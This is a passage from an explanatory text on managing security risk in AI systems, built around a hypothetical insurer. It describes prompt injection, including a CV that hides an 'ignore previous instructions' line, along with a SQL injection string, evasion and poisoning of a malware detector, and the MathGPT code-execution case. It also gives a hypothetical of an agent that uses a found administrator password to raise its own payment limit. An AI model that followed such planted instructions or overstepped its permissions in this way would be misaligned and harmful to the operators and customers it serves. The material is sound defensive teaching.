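# Security risk management for AI systems

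## Security risk, controls and the parts of an AI system

Security risk management for AI systems means protecting them from people who would steal them, corrupt them, disable them or use them against their owners. An organisation lists what it has to protect, works out who might attack and how, judges which attacks matter most, and chooses protections to match. Companies and governments have done the same for ordinary computer systems for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from that practice.

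An AI system here means a trained model together with the data, prompts, software, tools and infrastructure it works with. A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. For example, suppose an insurer gives its claims handlers an assistant that runs on a large language model, which is a model trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. The assistant can search the insurer's policy documents, open customers' files and send letters.

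### The vocabulary of risk

An asset is anything whose theft, corruption or loss would cause harm. The insurer's customer files are an asset, and so are the model and the instructions the insurer wrote for it. A threat is anything that could cause that harm. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates threat sources from threat events. A fraudster is a source, and the fraudster's attempt to read someone else's file is an event. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the event succeed. It would be a vulnerability if, for example, the assistant opened any file for anyone who asked.

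NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* combines four elements to assess risk: threats, vulnerabilities, the impact on the organisation's work, and the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability. A serious vulnerability carries little risk if nobody can reach it, and so does a determined attacker who finds no vulnerability to exploit.

A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk. The insurer could limit each handler to the files of their own cases, which is a technical control, or require a second person to approve large payments, which is an organisational one. Most organisations start from a baseline, a standard set of controls for systems of a given importance. A payroll database, for example, gets more controls than a less important system. An overlay adds to the baseline and changes it to fit one kind of system. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile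 for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) explains that NIST is developing overlays for AI. In ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, "baseline" instead means a minimum set of requirements for all AI systems that someone intends to deploy, whatever their importance.

Security controls never remove all risk. NIST's glossary defines *residual risk* as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". ETSI warns that "a higher level of risk" will remain in AI systems despite controls. It doesn't say what the risk is higher than, though the comparison is probably with ordinary software, and it gives no figure, so the warning is better read as expert judgement than as a measurement.

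Security specialists sort the harms by three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. It fails if a stranger questions a model until it reproduces personal details from its training data. Integrity means that nobody alters data or behaviour without authority. It fails if someone plants a false exclusion clause among the insurer's policy documents and the assistant quotes it to handlers. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. It fails if an attacker floods the assistant with very long requests, keeping its computers so busy that handlers get no answers. The meaning of integrity broadens most for AI systems, because an attacker can sometimes manipulate a model's output just by choosing the input, without changing any stored file.

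### The cycle of managing risk

Most methods follow the same steps: identify the risks, assess them, treat them, monitor the result, and begin again when something changes. At the insurer, one identified risk is that an outsider gets the assistant to reveal a customer's medical details. The insurer then assesses each risk by estimating its likelihood and impact. Many organisations keep their risks in a running list called a risk register. In the NIST draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, Witte (2026) recommends feeding these registers into the risk profile of the whole enterprise, so that senior managers see technology risks beside financial and legal ones.

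The insurer can treat a risk by reducing it with a control, avoiding it by removing the feature that creates it, sharing it with another company by contract, or accepting it. ETSI gives an example where avoidance fits well, in which a model handles images or sound as well as text but the system needs only one of these. The extra abilities give attackers more ways in without benefiting the insurer. ETSI also expects the organisation that deploys the system to consider cost and how much risk it is willing to bear.

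AI systems change often, so their security risks need ongoing monitoring and reassessment. ETSI requires a new review of threats whenever someone adds or changes a setting, at any stage of the system's life. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests.

The names of the steps vary enough to mislead. In 2011, NIST set out a four-step process for federal agencies and contractors: framing risk, assessing it, responding to it and monitoring it. Others call the third step treating risk. NIST also publishes the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that sorts security work into six functions. Witte lists these as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover, where "Respond" means dealing with an incident that is already under way. ETSI defines risk assessment as identifying, analysing and mitigating threats, so its definition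 includes treatment. A narrower definition, in which assessment ends with a judgement about the risk and the choice of controls comes afterwards, is more useful for following the argument step by step.

### The bodies that write the guidance

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), lists its AI work as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and the application of best practices. Its security guidelines are for federal information systems outside national security, though private companies also use them widely. Much of its material on AI security is still in draft. Megas and colleagues published their profile in December 2025 as an "initial preliminary draft". By January 2026, NIST had released a concept paper for its AI overlays and an annotated outline of only one of them.

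The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a non-profit association, adopted its AI security standard on 8 December 2025. It gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish the standard as their own and withdraw anything that conflicted with it. The standard's thirteen principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. In the text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

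The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards labelled ISO/IEC. ETSI refers to two of them, ISO/IEC 22989 on AI concepts and terminology and ISO/IEC 27001 on how an organisation manages information security in general. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, issued guidelines for secure AI development in 2023, and ETSI cites them under seven of its thirteen principles. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps government agencies and the operators of essential services defend their systems. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

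The phrase "Super Intelligence" in that title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. An executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The requirement covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but exempts old rules, contracts and grants, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The technology is the same. Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, a legal analysis from the following day, points out that the order takes its definition of SI from the existing statutory definition of AI. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition to put before Congress.

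In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Readers who assume that meaning will misread NIST documents, where "SI" includes modest systems such as a model that predicts which customers will cancel. Usage also varies across government. Giella found federal web pages that mix "superintelligence" and "AI", and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "AI".

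NIST documents now use both "AI" and "SI" (super intelligence). On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its overlay project, formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), but left earlier documents unchanged. A November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), applies the new name to a workshop held in May, before the order existed. The newest edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks, the draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), keeps its old title but refers to "SI systems" in the abstract. Its number is now SP 2400-102, while earlier editions were numbered NIST AI 100-2. Anyone searching for American guidance has to try both terms. They mean the same thing in these documents, so the text below uses "AI" for both, except in official titles.

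### What an AI system consists of

A model is a function *f*(*x*, *w*) that turns an input *x* and a set of weights *w* into an output. The weights are numbers that determine how the model behaves, and a large language model has billions of them. Training is a search for values of *w* that make the model's errors on the training data small.

Training a language model works roughly as follows. The developer's software takes a passage of text, hides the next word, and has the model assign a probability to every candidate. It checks the probability given to the true word and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised it. It then repeats this for the next word, and so on, an enormous number of times. ETSI defines training as exposing a model to labelled data and adjusting its parameters to minimise errors. This definition fits a fraud detector better, because people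 have labelled its training data by marking old claims as honest or fraudulent, whereas a language model's labels are the hidden words already in the text. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, and they hold back some test data to check the result.

This stage produces two assets, the training data and the model's weights. The training data may contain private records, and anyone able to alter it can influence the finished model. ETSI expects developers to discover such tampering only after training, if at all. The weights are stored as files, and someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

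During inference, when the model is in use, *w* normally stays fixed and only *x* changes. Suppose a handler at the insurer asks whether a policy covers a burst pipe. Software first assembles the model's full input, or prompt. It starts with the system prompt, the insurer's standing instructions to answer only questions about claims, quote the policy and never promise payment. A search component adds the retrieved documents, which are passages from the policy documents that look relevant. The conversation so far and the new question follow. The model processes all of this as one sequence and calculates probabilities for the next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

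Tools extend the same loop. The model can produce text in an agreed format that requests an action, such as opening file 4471. The surrounding software recognises the format, opens the file and appends its contents to the sequence, and the model continues from there. The model itself produces only text. Ordinary software opens the files and sends the letters, and it can also reject a request, so the insurer can place a control there. NIST, NSA and CISA call this software scaffolding, and describe an agent system as typically at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools in pursuit of a goal. The insurer's assistant becomes an agent when it sends letters to settle a claim, choosing the steps as it goes.

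The serving infrastructure underlies all this. It consists of the computers that run the model, the storage that holds the weights, the login system, the logs, and the application programming interface (API) that other programs send requests to. Most of it would be familiar to any security team. A thief with the password to the storage can take the weights without knowing anything about machine learning.

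Not every AI system has the same parts. A fraud detector has training data, weights and infrastructure, but no system prompt and usually no retrieved documents. Megas and colleagues decline to define AI and cover a wider range of systems, including search engines and expert systems. Some of these follow rules that people wrote by hand, so they have no learned weights to steal. For systems that do learn, NIST names training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as examples of components that its overlays address.

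The parts also have different owners. ETSI calls the party that creates or adapts a model the developer, and the party that deploys and maintains it the system operator. A third role, the data custodian, controls permissions for the data and is responsible for its integrity. If the insurer rents its model from an AI company, that company is the developer and holds the training data and the weights, while the insurer, as system operator, controls the system prompt, the policy documents and the tools. If the insurer fine-tunes the model on its own past claims, it becomes a developer as well. This split limits what each side can check. An operator can rarely inspect the data behind a rented model, and a developer may never learn which tools its customers have attached. ETSI therefore requires developers to tell operators about any threat the developers cannot resolve, so that operators can account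 for it in their own assessments.

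## Telling AI as the thing protected from AI as a security tool

Before listing assets or threats, organisations have to decide what part AI plays in the harm that concerns them. AI can be the target of an attack, the defender's tool or the attacker's tool. The insurer's claims assistant is a target when a stranger tricks it into opening a customer's file. A model that monitors the insurer's network for suspicious logins is a defender's tool. A language model is an attacker's tool when a fraudster uses it to write a convincing email in the name of a repair firm.

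What an insurer has to examine depends on the role AI plays. When AI is the target of an attack, the insurer examines the model, its data, its prompts and its tools. When AI is a defensive tool, the insurer mainly examines how many attacks it catches and how many false alarms it raises. When AI is the attacker's tool, the weak points are the insurer's staff and ordinary computers, and even a company that has never bought an AI product receives AI-written fraud.

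A model's role depends on the scenario, so one model can have several roles. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a letter, and an insurer's AI assistant follows them and sends a customer's payment details to a false address. Although the attacker is using the assistant, the insurer should assess it as a target, because both the weakness and the possible controls are in the insurer's own system. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask who runs the AI and which system the attack acts on.

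### Secure, Defend and Thwart

Megas and colleagues use the same three roles in their draft Cyber AI Profile. A profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to the needs of one community, and NIST has already written profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. The framework lists 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as keeping tested backups of data. The draft goes through them and proposes priorities and advice under three headings, which NIST calls focus areas:

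- **Secure** covers AI as a target. It includes the AI systems, their supply chains, and the other systems and data they rely on. One of the examples is an insurance company that uses AI to set premiums.
- **Defend** covers AI as a defender's tool, for instance to sort real threats from the noise in a large volume of alerts. It also covers the new risks that come with using AI this way, so it overlaps with Secure.
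- **Thwart** covers AI as the attacker's tool. The examples are phishing with faked audio and video, newly generated malware, and AI agents that carry out successive stages of an attack, from scanning a network to collecting its data.

Megas and colleagues propose a priority for each outcome in each area. A 1 means high priority, to address first with the resources available, a 2 means moderate, and a 3 means "foundational". They don't call a 3 "low" because they want organisations to consider every outcome. The three outcomes below show how much priorities can differ between areas.

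| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making supply chain risk part of the wider risk assessment | 1: treat data as seriously as software | 2: keep compromised models and poisoned data from weakening defences | 3: standard practice |
| Combining information from several sources to understand an event | 3: standard practice | 1: use AI to find patterns across many logs | 2: standard practice |
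| Receiving and acting on reports of vulnerabilities | 3: standard practice | 3: standard practice | 1: standard practice, with more urgency |

The supply chain outcome ranks highest under Secure because an AI system depends on its data as well as its code. A buyer of ordinary software checks where the program came from, and the insurer must also check where the training data and policy documents came from.

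The second outcome is combining scattered evidence. A login at three in the morning or a large download may mean little alone, but together they can reveal an intruder. This outcome ranks highest under Defend because AI is useful for this work and because a defensive model detects more when it can use several logs.

Vulnerability reports are a different case, because AI doesn't change what the insurer should do. If an outside researcher reports a flaw in the insurer's website, someone has to read the report, check the flaw and fix it. Megas and colleagues raise the priority under Thwart only because attackers with AI may exploit such flaws faster and on a larger scale.

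Advice can also differ where the priority is the same. Basic staff training has priority 1 in all three areas, but its content varies. Under Secure, staff learn about the limits of models and about adversarial input, which is designed to make a model fail. Under Defend, security analysts learn to check an AI tool's output for invented facts and signs of manipulation before acting on it. Under Thwart, everyone learns to recognise AI-made phishing. An insurer that ran only the phishing course could accurately say it had trained its staff in AI security, but its claims handlers would not have been taught about adversarial text in a customer's letter.

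The numbers need some caution because Megas and colleagues call the ranking "a subjective exercise" and base it on expertise and observations in the field, not on attack frequencies or losses. The ranking also isn't fully consistent. The advice to keep tested backups of models, training data and settings appears in identical words under Secure and Defend, but it is ranked 2 in one and 3 in the other, and the draft doesn't explain why. An organisation whose system falls under both headings would do well to use the more urgent number.

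Much of the draft also refers readers to ordinary security practices. It notes that standard cybersecurity practices apply to seven of its ten supply chain outcomes under Secure and to all ten under Thwart. This fits a view that the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, gave NIST before the draft was written. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Profile for NIST CSF Would Help Risk Management Pros* summarises the group's position that AI brings new challenges, but advances in AI don't in themselves require fundamental changes to how organisations handle cybersecurity.

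### What has happened to the draft since

NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026 and held a workshop on it that month. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published in August as NIST IR 8607, lists the main themes. Participants discussed governance, the ways attackers can reach AI systems, and opportunities for AI in defence. They also wanted consistent terms for AI, guidance tied to specific risks, worked use cases, and a profile that would stay stable over time. *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) covers an earlier workshop, held in April 2025 before there was a draft.

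Three online working sessions followed in April and May 2026. NIST had planned to release a fuller version, the "initial public draft", during 2026. In mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no later draft. The page keeps the three focus areas under slightly different names, so they will probably remain. The individual priorities are less certain, since Megas and colleagues warn that significant changes are possible before the final version.

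Barbara Cuthill, one of the draft's authors, said that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three" areas. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean every organisation needs all three at once, and Megas and colleagues allow an organisation to take them one at a time.

### A malware detector in the risk register

The roles are hardest to keep apart when the AI system is a security product. Suppose the insurer scans every email attachment with a malware detector. The detector's developer trained its model on many harmless and malicious files. The model scores each attachment, and the surrounding software quarantines any file whose score passes a threshold.

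The detector first appears in the register as a control for the risk that a malicious attachment infects a handler's computer. To judge how much the detector lowers the likelihood of infection, the insurer needs to measure its *recall*, the share of malicious files that it catches, and its *precision*, the share of quarantined files that are malicious.

Suppose 1,000 malicious files arrive in a year. The detector quarantines 1,225 files, of which 980 are malicious. Its recall is 980/1,000, or 98%, and its precision is 980/1,225, or 80%. It misses 20 malicious files and quarantines 245 harmless ones.

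Megas and colleagues advise organisations to choose measurements that match their goals, and warn that the F1 score can hide what matters. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), or about 0.88 here. A detector with the two figures reversed, 98% precision and 80% recall, has the same F1 score but misses 200 malicious files instead of 20.

The detector is also an asset that people can attack. One method is evasion, which means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. A malware author could buy the same product and repeatedly test and slightly change a file until its score falls below the threshold. The measured recall of 98% is then a poor guide to whether the detector will catch that file, because the author selected it to evade detection.

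Even a small share of such files changes the result. Suppose that attackers have adapted 100 of the 1,000 malicious files and the detector catches only 10 of those. It misses the other 90, plus 2% of the 900 unadapted files (18), for a total of 108. That is more than five times the number in the control entry. These figures are invented, but for any detector, recall measured on ordinary malware overstates protection against people who have studied the detector.

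The other method is data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in training data to change what a model learns. Megas and colleagues describe how this could happen to a detector that monitors a network and keeps learning from daily activity. An attacker finds a way to set off the detector's alarm without disturbing the network, and does so repeatedly. The detector learns to treat the behaviour as a false alarm and stops reporting it, so the attacker can then continue unnoticed. The case is hypothetical, and the draft cites no real incident. A malware detector would be open to the same attack if it learned from the insurer's decisions about quarantined files.

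The insurer therefore needs two entries, which could look like this:

| | Entry 1: malware by email | Entry 2: attack on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the detector | Control | Asset |
| What could happen | A malicious attachment infects a handler's computer | An attacker evades the detector or poisons its training data |
| What the insurer could lose | Customer files and working computers | A reliable detector, and the protection it gives |
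| Evidence to collect | Precision and recall on recent files | Recall on deliberately altered files; a list of who can change the model, its data and its threshold |
| Possible treatment | Adjust the threshold; have a person review doubtful files | Check new training data or stop learning from live use; keep a clean backup of the model |
| Who acts | The insurer's security team | The security team and the detector's developer |

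If the insurer writes only the first entry, it treats the detector as a fixed safeguard with a known recall. Nobody tests it with altered files or asks where its training data comes from. The estimate of residual risk is then too low, especially for the attackers who try hardest. After a poisoning attack, the insurer might also have no clean version of the detector to restore.

With only the second entry, nobody has recorded that the detector is the main protection against malicious email. If the security team suspects poisoning and takes the detector offline for a week, that may be the right way to protect the detector, but nobody arranges a substitute. Stopping the detector from learning from live use makes poisoning harder, but the detector may then fall behind new malware, and without the first entry, nobody tracks how much it misses.

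The two entries should refer to each other, so that a change in one prompts a review of the other. The draft's advice under Defend supports this, although it doesn't call for paired entries. Megas and colleagues recommend identifying which defences rely on AI, listing each model with its connections and permissions, and ranking defensive models by the harm that compromising them would cause.

Attackers' use of AI fits into the first entry and doesn't need a third one, because the harm and most of the possible treatments are the same. Some antivirus programs look for signatures, patterns known from earlier malware, and AI can generate new malware that matches none of them. This makes a successful infection more likely, so the insurer should revise its estimate for malicious email.

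### Errors and bias with no attacker

AI systems can also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. Suppose the insurer's fraud detector flags honest claims from one district far too often. Investigators used to examine that district more closely, so they found more fraud there, and the model learned the pattern from their records. This unfair treatment of customers belongs to AI risk management in the wider sense, which covers errors, bias and other failures of responsible use as well as security. NIST has a separate guide for it, the AI Risk Management Framework, which refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework for the security part. Megas and colleagues limit their profile to cybersecurity.

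Attacks and ordinary faults can look alike from the outside. An insurer's fraud detector might make wrong decisions about claims because its training data is biased, or because a criminal group slipped mislabelled claims into the data so that the detector would pass the group's false claims. Only the history of the data shows whether someone interfered. Better data may correct the bias, but after a poisoning attack the insurer must also find out how the group got in, or the group can do the same again.

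The draft doesn't keep strictly to this boundary. Its advice on likelihood and impact lists "concept drift" among new attack vectors, next to data poisoning. Concept drift means that the world has changed since training, so the patterns a model learned no longer hold, and this can happen without an attacker. For example, a fraud detector can drift just because repair costs have gone up.

Some overlap is justified, however, because unintended errors can also weaken security. A malware detector trained on few files in Welsh, for example, may miss malicious ones in that language, and an attacker who notices this can exploit it repeatedly. A workable rule is to enter an error in the security register if someone could exploit it or if it weakens a control. The insurer can handle the remaining errors through its wider AI risk management, with a note to review them if evidence of interference turns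 up.

### The system as target and as source

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA distinguished a further case, in which AI agents do something nobody told them to do. None of the three roles fits this case well, because there may be no attacker. The agencies call it an "SI control incident" and define it as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to limit the agent's task or ensure human oversight.

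US law already defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. The definition also covers violations of law or security policy, and imminent threats of either kind. Unlike a cybersecurity incident, which targets a system or its information, a control incident originates from an AI system.

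Suppose the insurer tells its assistant to clear a backlog of claims. The assistant reaches its payment limit, finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to raise the limit. If nobody directed it to do this, the assistant is the source of a control incident.

Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents can overlap. The agencies mention an agent that compromises another organisation's computer system without permission. A control incident can also happen outside computer security, for instance when an agent moves physical machinery or makes a payment without authority.

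The agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. In a footnote, they count an action that results from prompt injection (text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions) as instructed, so they don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat an intentional backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone built into a model to trigger later, the same way. If hidden text in a customer's letter makes an insurer's assistant send out another customer's file, the assistant has followed an attacker's instructions, and the insurer should record a cybersecurity incident in which its own system was the target.

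Investigators may not know at first which kind of incident they have. An agent that sends out a confidential file looks the same whether or not it was following hidden instructions, so investigators need a record of everything the model read. Incidents are even harder to classify when an attacker hides an instruction to send one file and the agent goes on to copy the whole folder. The attacker directed the first action but perhaps not the rest, and it is unclear from the footnote how to classify the extra copying.

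## Why AI systems got their own security methods

Long before an insurer had a claims assistant, its security team could assess risk, and it checked suppliers, fixed known flaws and limited who could open which file. Since 2023, governments and standards bodies have written separate guidance for AI. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives AI's "distinct differences to software" as the reason. Its examples are data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, "model obfuscation" and differences in how organisations manage data. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a customer's letter. ETSI's standard gives the same list but doesn't define model obfuscation. The term probably means that outsiders can't see how a model arrives at its output.

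AI systems need their own security methods only where ordinary ones fall short. The argument that they do fall short rests on four claims. A language model takes instructions and data through the same channel. It learned its behaviour from examples, so a flaw may have no line of code to patch. Its training data is a supply chain that is hard to inspect. And an update to the model can change behaviour everywhere it is used at once.

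### SQL injection and prompt injection

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC article of December 2025, argues that many security specialists misjudge prompt injection because it resembles an attack they know well. (The NCSC signs such articles with a first name and an initial.) SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose the insurer's website lets customers look up a claim by number. The website's program pastes whatever the customer typed into a command:

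`SELECT * FROM claims WHERE number = '4471'`

The database returns claim 4471. Now an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` in place of a number, and the command becomes:

`SELECT * FROM claims WHERE number = '' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the claim number early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the attacker receives every claim in the table.

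A parameterised query prevents this attack. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the claim number, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then sends the customer's text separately, and the database treats it only as a value to compare, never as an instruction, whatever it contains. If an attacker types `' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for a claim with exactly that number and finds none.

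A language model processes the system prompt, the documents and the question as one sequence, so it cannot set its instructions before the data arrives. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's sentence as text.

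Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritize the recruiter's instructions. David C accepts that such measures make an attack harder. But the marks are more text in the same sequence, and the model's tendency to follow them is learned, so a well-chosen sentence may overcome it. Blocking known phrases helps even less, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

David C therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In ordinary security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater ones. The insurer's assistant fits the description if it can open any customer's file and reads letters from people who can't. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C thinks nobody can fully fix it in a language model, so the insurer should limit what the assistant can do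 while it reads a stranger's letter. If the insurer can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

David C infers this from how current models work, without experimental evidence, and says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever find a proper cure. How the models work makes that plausible. The article's historical warning has less support. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had adopted databases without protecting them, and is now rare, but gives no figures.

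The one-channel problem is also specific to language models. A fraud detector that receives a row of numbers has no instructions for an attacker to override. The proposed remedy, restricting privileges, is old, but the reason for using it is new. A web developer who treats prompt injection like SQL injection will look for the equivalent of a parameterised query, install a product advertised as one, and close the entry in the risk register, though on David C's account the entry has to stay open.

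### Flaws without a line of code

*Thinking about the security of AI systems*, an August 2023 NCSC article by Martin R, describes an ordinary software flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine learning projects. In March 2023, researchers found that a remote attacker could read any file on a computer running the MLflow server. The developers quickly fixed the flaw in the usual way, by releasing a new version, and users who installed it no longer had the problem.

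Suppose the insurer's malware detector gives a malicious file a harmless score. The score depends on many weights together, so the developer can't point to a faulty line of code. The developer can add the file to the training data and retrain the detector. The retrained detector may classify that file correctly but miss a slightly altered copy, and it may misclassify files it used to get right.

This troubles security specialists because "software security relies on understanding how a component or system works", a sentence quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, which covers the NCSC's machine learning principles. Even the developer only partly understands how a trained model works. ETSI allows for this problem by requiring developers to provide security patches "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they can't provide updates.

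The available defences don't close the gap. NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* warned that many may be imperfect or untested outside research. A later version, *Machine learning principles*, still refers to significant limitations in existing defences. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* reports that another NCSC paper found dedicated protections are often neither mature nor widely deployed. These are one agency's judgements, not measurements, but at least one specialist at NIST, the computer scientist Apostol Vassilev, agrees. SecurityWeek quotes him as saying that there are "theoretical problems with securing AI algorithms that simply haven't been solved yet".

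Still, flaws in a model don't always have to be fixed in the model. Martin R recounts an attack on MathGPT, an application that turned mathematical questions into code and ran it. A security researcher submitted text that made the application run other code, and extracted a secret key from the computer that hosted it. The model produced the code the attacker wanted, but the harm also depended on an ordinary design decision to run that code where it could reach the key. Isolating the code would have protected the key whatever the model wrote.

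The claim about patching is therefore true of models but only partly true of AI systems. The insurer's team could wait for the developer to fix MLflow, but it can't always do that with a model. It has to assume that some flaws will stay in the model and limit the damage they can do, for example with software that rejects any payment above a set amount.

### Training data and model updates

Attackers also exploit the supply chain of ordinary software. In December 2022, someone uploaded malicious files to a public code repository under the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. Installation software normally gave priority to the public repository, so many users received the false version, which collected sensitive information from their machines. Martin R uses the case to show that AI developers need standard supply chain checks.

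One such check is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. If anyone alters the file, the fingerprint changes. A buyer can use it to confirm that a program or dataset is the one the supplier released. But it only shows that the data hasn't changed since someone computed the fingerprint. If an attacker planted a false passage on a web page before the developer collected the page, the fingerprint is computed from the poisoned copy and the check still passes.

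Reading training data also helps less than reading code. A reviewer who opens a malicious program may find the instruction that sends passwords to a stranger, but a poisoned training example can look like an ordinary sentence and does harm only through its effect on the weights. There is also far more to read, because developers of language models typically scrape enormous amounts of text from the open internet. Martin R cites research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showing that attackers could feasibly poison very large models through a very small part of their training data. Deleting a poisoned example after training doesn't undo its effect, because the weights already reflect it.

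This is a good reason for methods specific to AI, but its strength depends on the data. An insurer that trains a fraud detector only on its own past claims can trace each record to a file and a person, so it needs careful record-keeping more than a new discipline. An insurer that rents a language model has to rely on the developer to trace the training data, much as it relies on the maker of any program whose code it can't see.

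The claim about updates is weaker. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, an August 2023 article, David C warned that the model behind an API might change and break a customer's existing prompts. Ordinary online software can also change for every customer on the same day, but a change to a model can reach further. Correcting how a website displays dates usually leaves the rest of the site working as before. New weights are used in every answer, so the insurer can't assume that the updated model still obeys "never promise payment".

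NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* recommends that providers offer customers previews and versioned APIs. A versioned API lets a customer stay on the old model while testing the new one. Software companies have long handled updates this way, so model updates justify more testing but hardly a separate security method.

### The case for treating AI as ordinary software

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, an article CISA published in August 2023, Lai and Spring write that "AI is a type of software system." "Secure by design" means that manufacturers build in protection from the start and deliver products that are safe to use without extra cost or much adjustment. Lai and Spring want AI developers to apply existing practices to design, testing, data management, incidents and the end of a product's life. They complain that AI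 engineers have too often skipped these practices.

In their central argument, Lai and Spring consider what attackers want and conclude that problems specific to AI matter primarily when the rest of the system is secure. Suppose a criminal group wants the insurer's fraud detector to approve its false claims. The group could study the detector and craft claims that score as honest. But if the insurer's server has a well-known unpatched flaw, the group can break in and change the scores directly, which attackers already know how to do. The insurer would therefore do better to secure its server before paying for specialists in adversarial inputs.

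Several of the cases that Martin R collected support this. The weaknesses in MLflow and the false PyTorch component didn't require attackers to manipulate a model's behaviour. Attacks through Pickle, a Python library that many developers use to save and load models, don't require it either. Loading a Pickle file can run any code placed in it, so a developer who downloads a model from a stranger may give an attacker control of the whole computer. Safer file formats and trusted sources reduce that risk. But Martin R chose these cases to make a point about basic security, so they don't show what share of all attacks is ordinary.

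Lai and Spring also concede that some problems would remain even if AI developers adopted every standard practice. An attacker can alter an image so that a car misreads the road or a security camera misses an object. They regard this as conceptually similar to older input-checking problems but different in practice. They add that attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model, so a cautious organisation would restrict access to the model as tightly as access to the data. It would have no reason to do so if it thought of the model as just another program file.

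The argument that criminals prefer the easier route can also support the opposite conclusion, because breaking into a server isn't always easier. Anyone can write to an insurer, and if the assistant reads letters and can send out customers' files, a sentence hidden in a letter may achieve what would otherwise take a stolen password. Lai and Spring's order of priorities therefore suits a fraud detector on a neglected server better than an AI agent that handles messages from the public.

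Businesses objected mainly to duplication. In its response to a draft of the UK Code, techUK (2024), a trade association with more than 1,000 member companies, called the overlap between secure AI and secure software "total". It accepted that AI brings additional risks and controls, but argued that an AI code should contain everything in the government's planned code for software vendors, plus the additions. Instead, the two drafts differed almost completely, starting with their principles. A company that builds AI into its software would have to compare them line by line, and compare both with ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST guidance that its customers already demand.

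The people who would do that work are scarce. If an insurer's few security specialists spend a month matching one list of supplier checks to another, they have a month less for fixing servers. Most of the techUK members who contributed to the response saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to apply existing standards to AI first, find the gaps, and add the missing controls through the normal process of revising those standards. Members would have to pay to comply with a new code, so they had an interest in the answer, but the comparison of the two drafts doesn't depend on it.

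### From the 2023 guidelines to a European Standard

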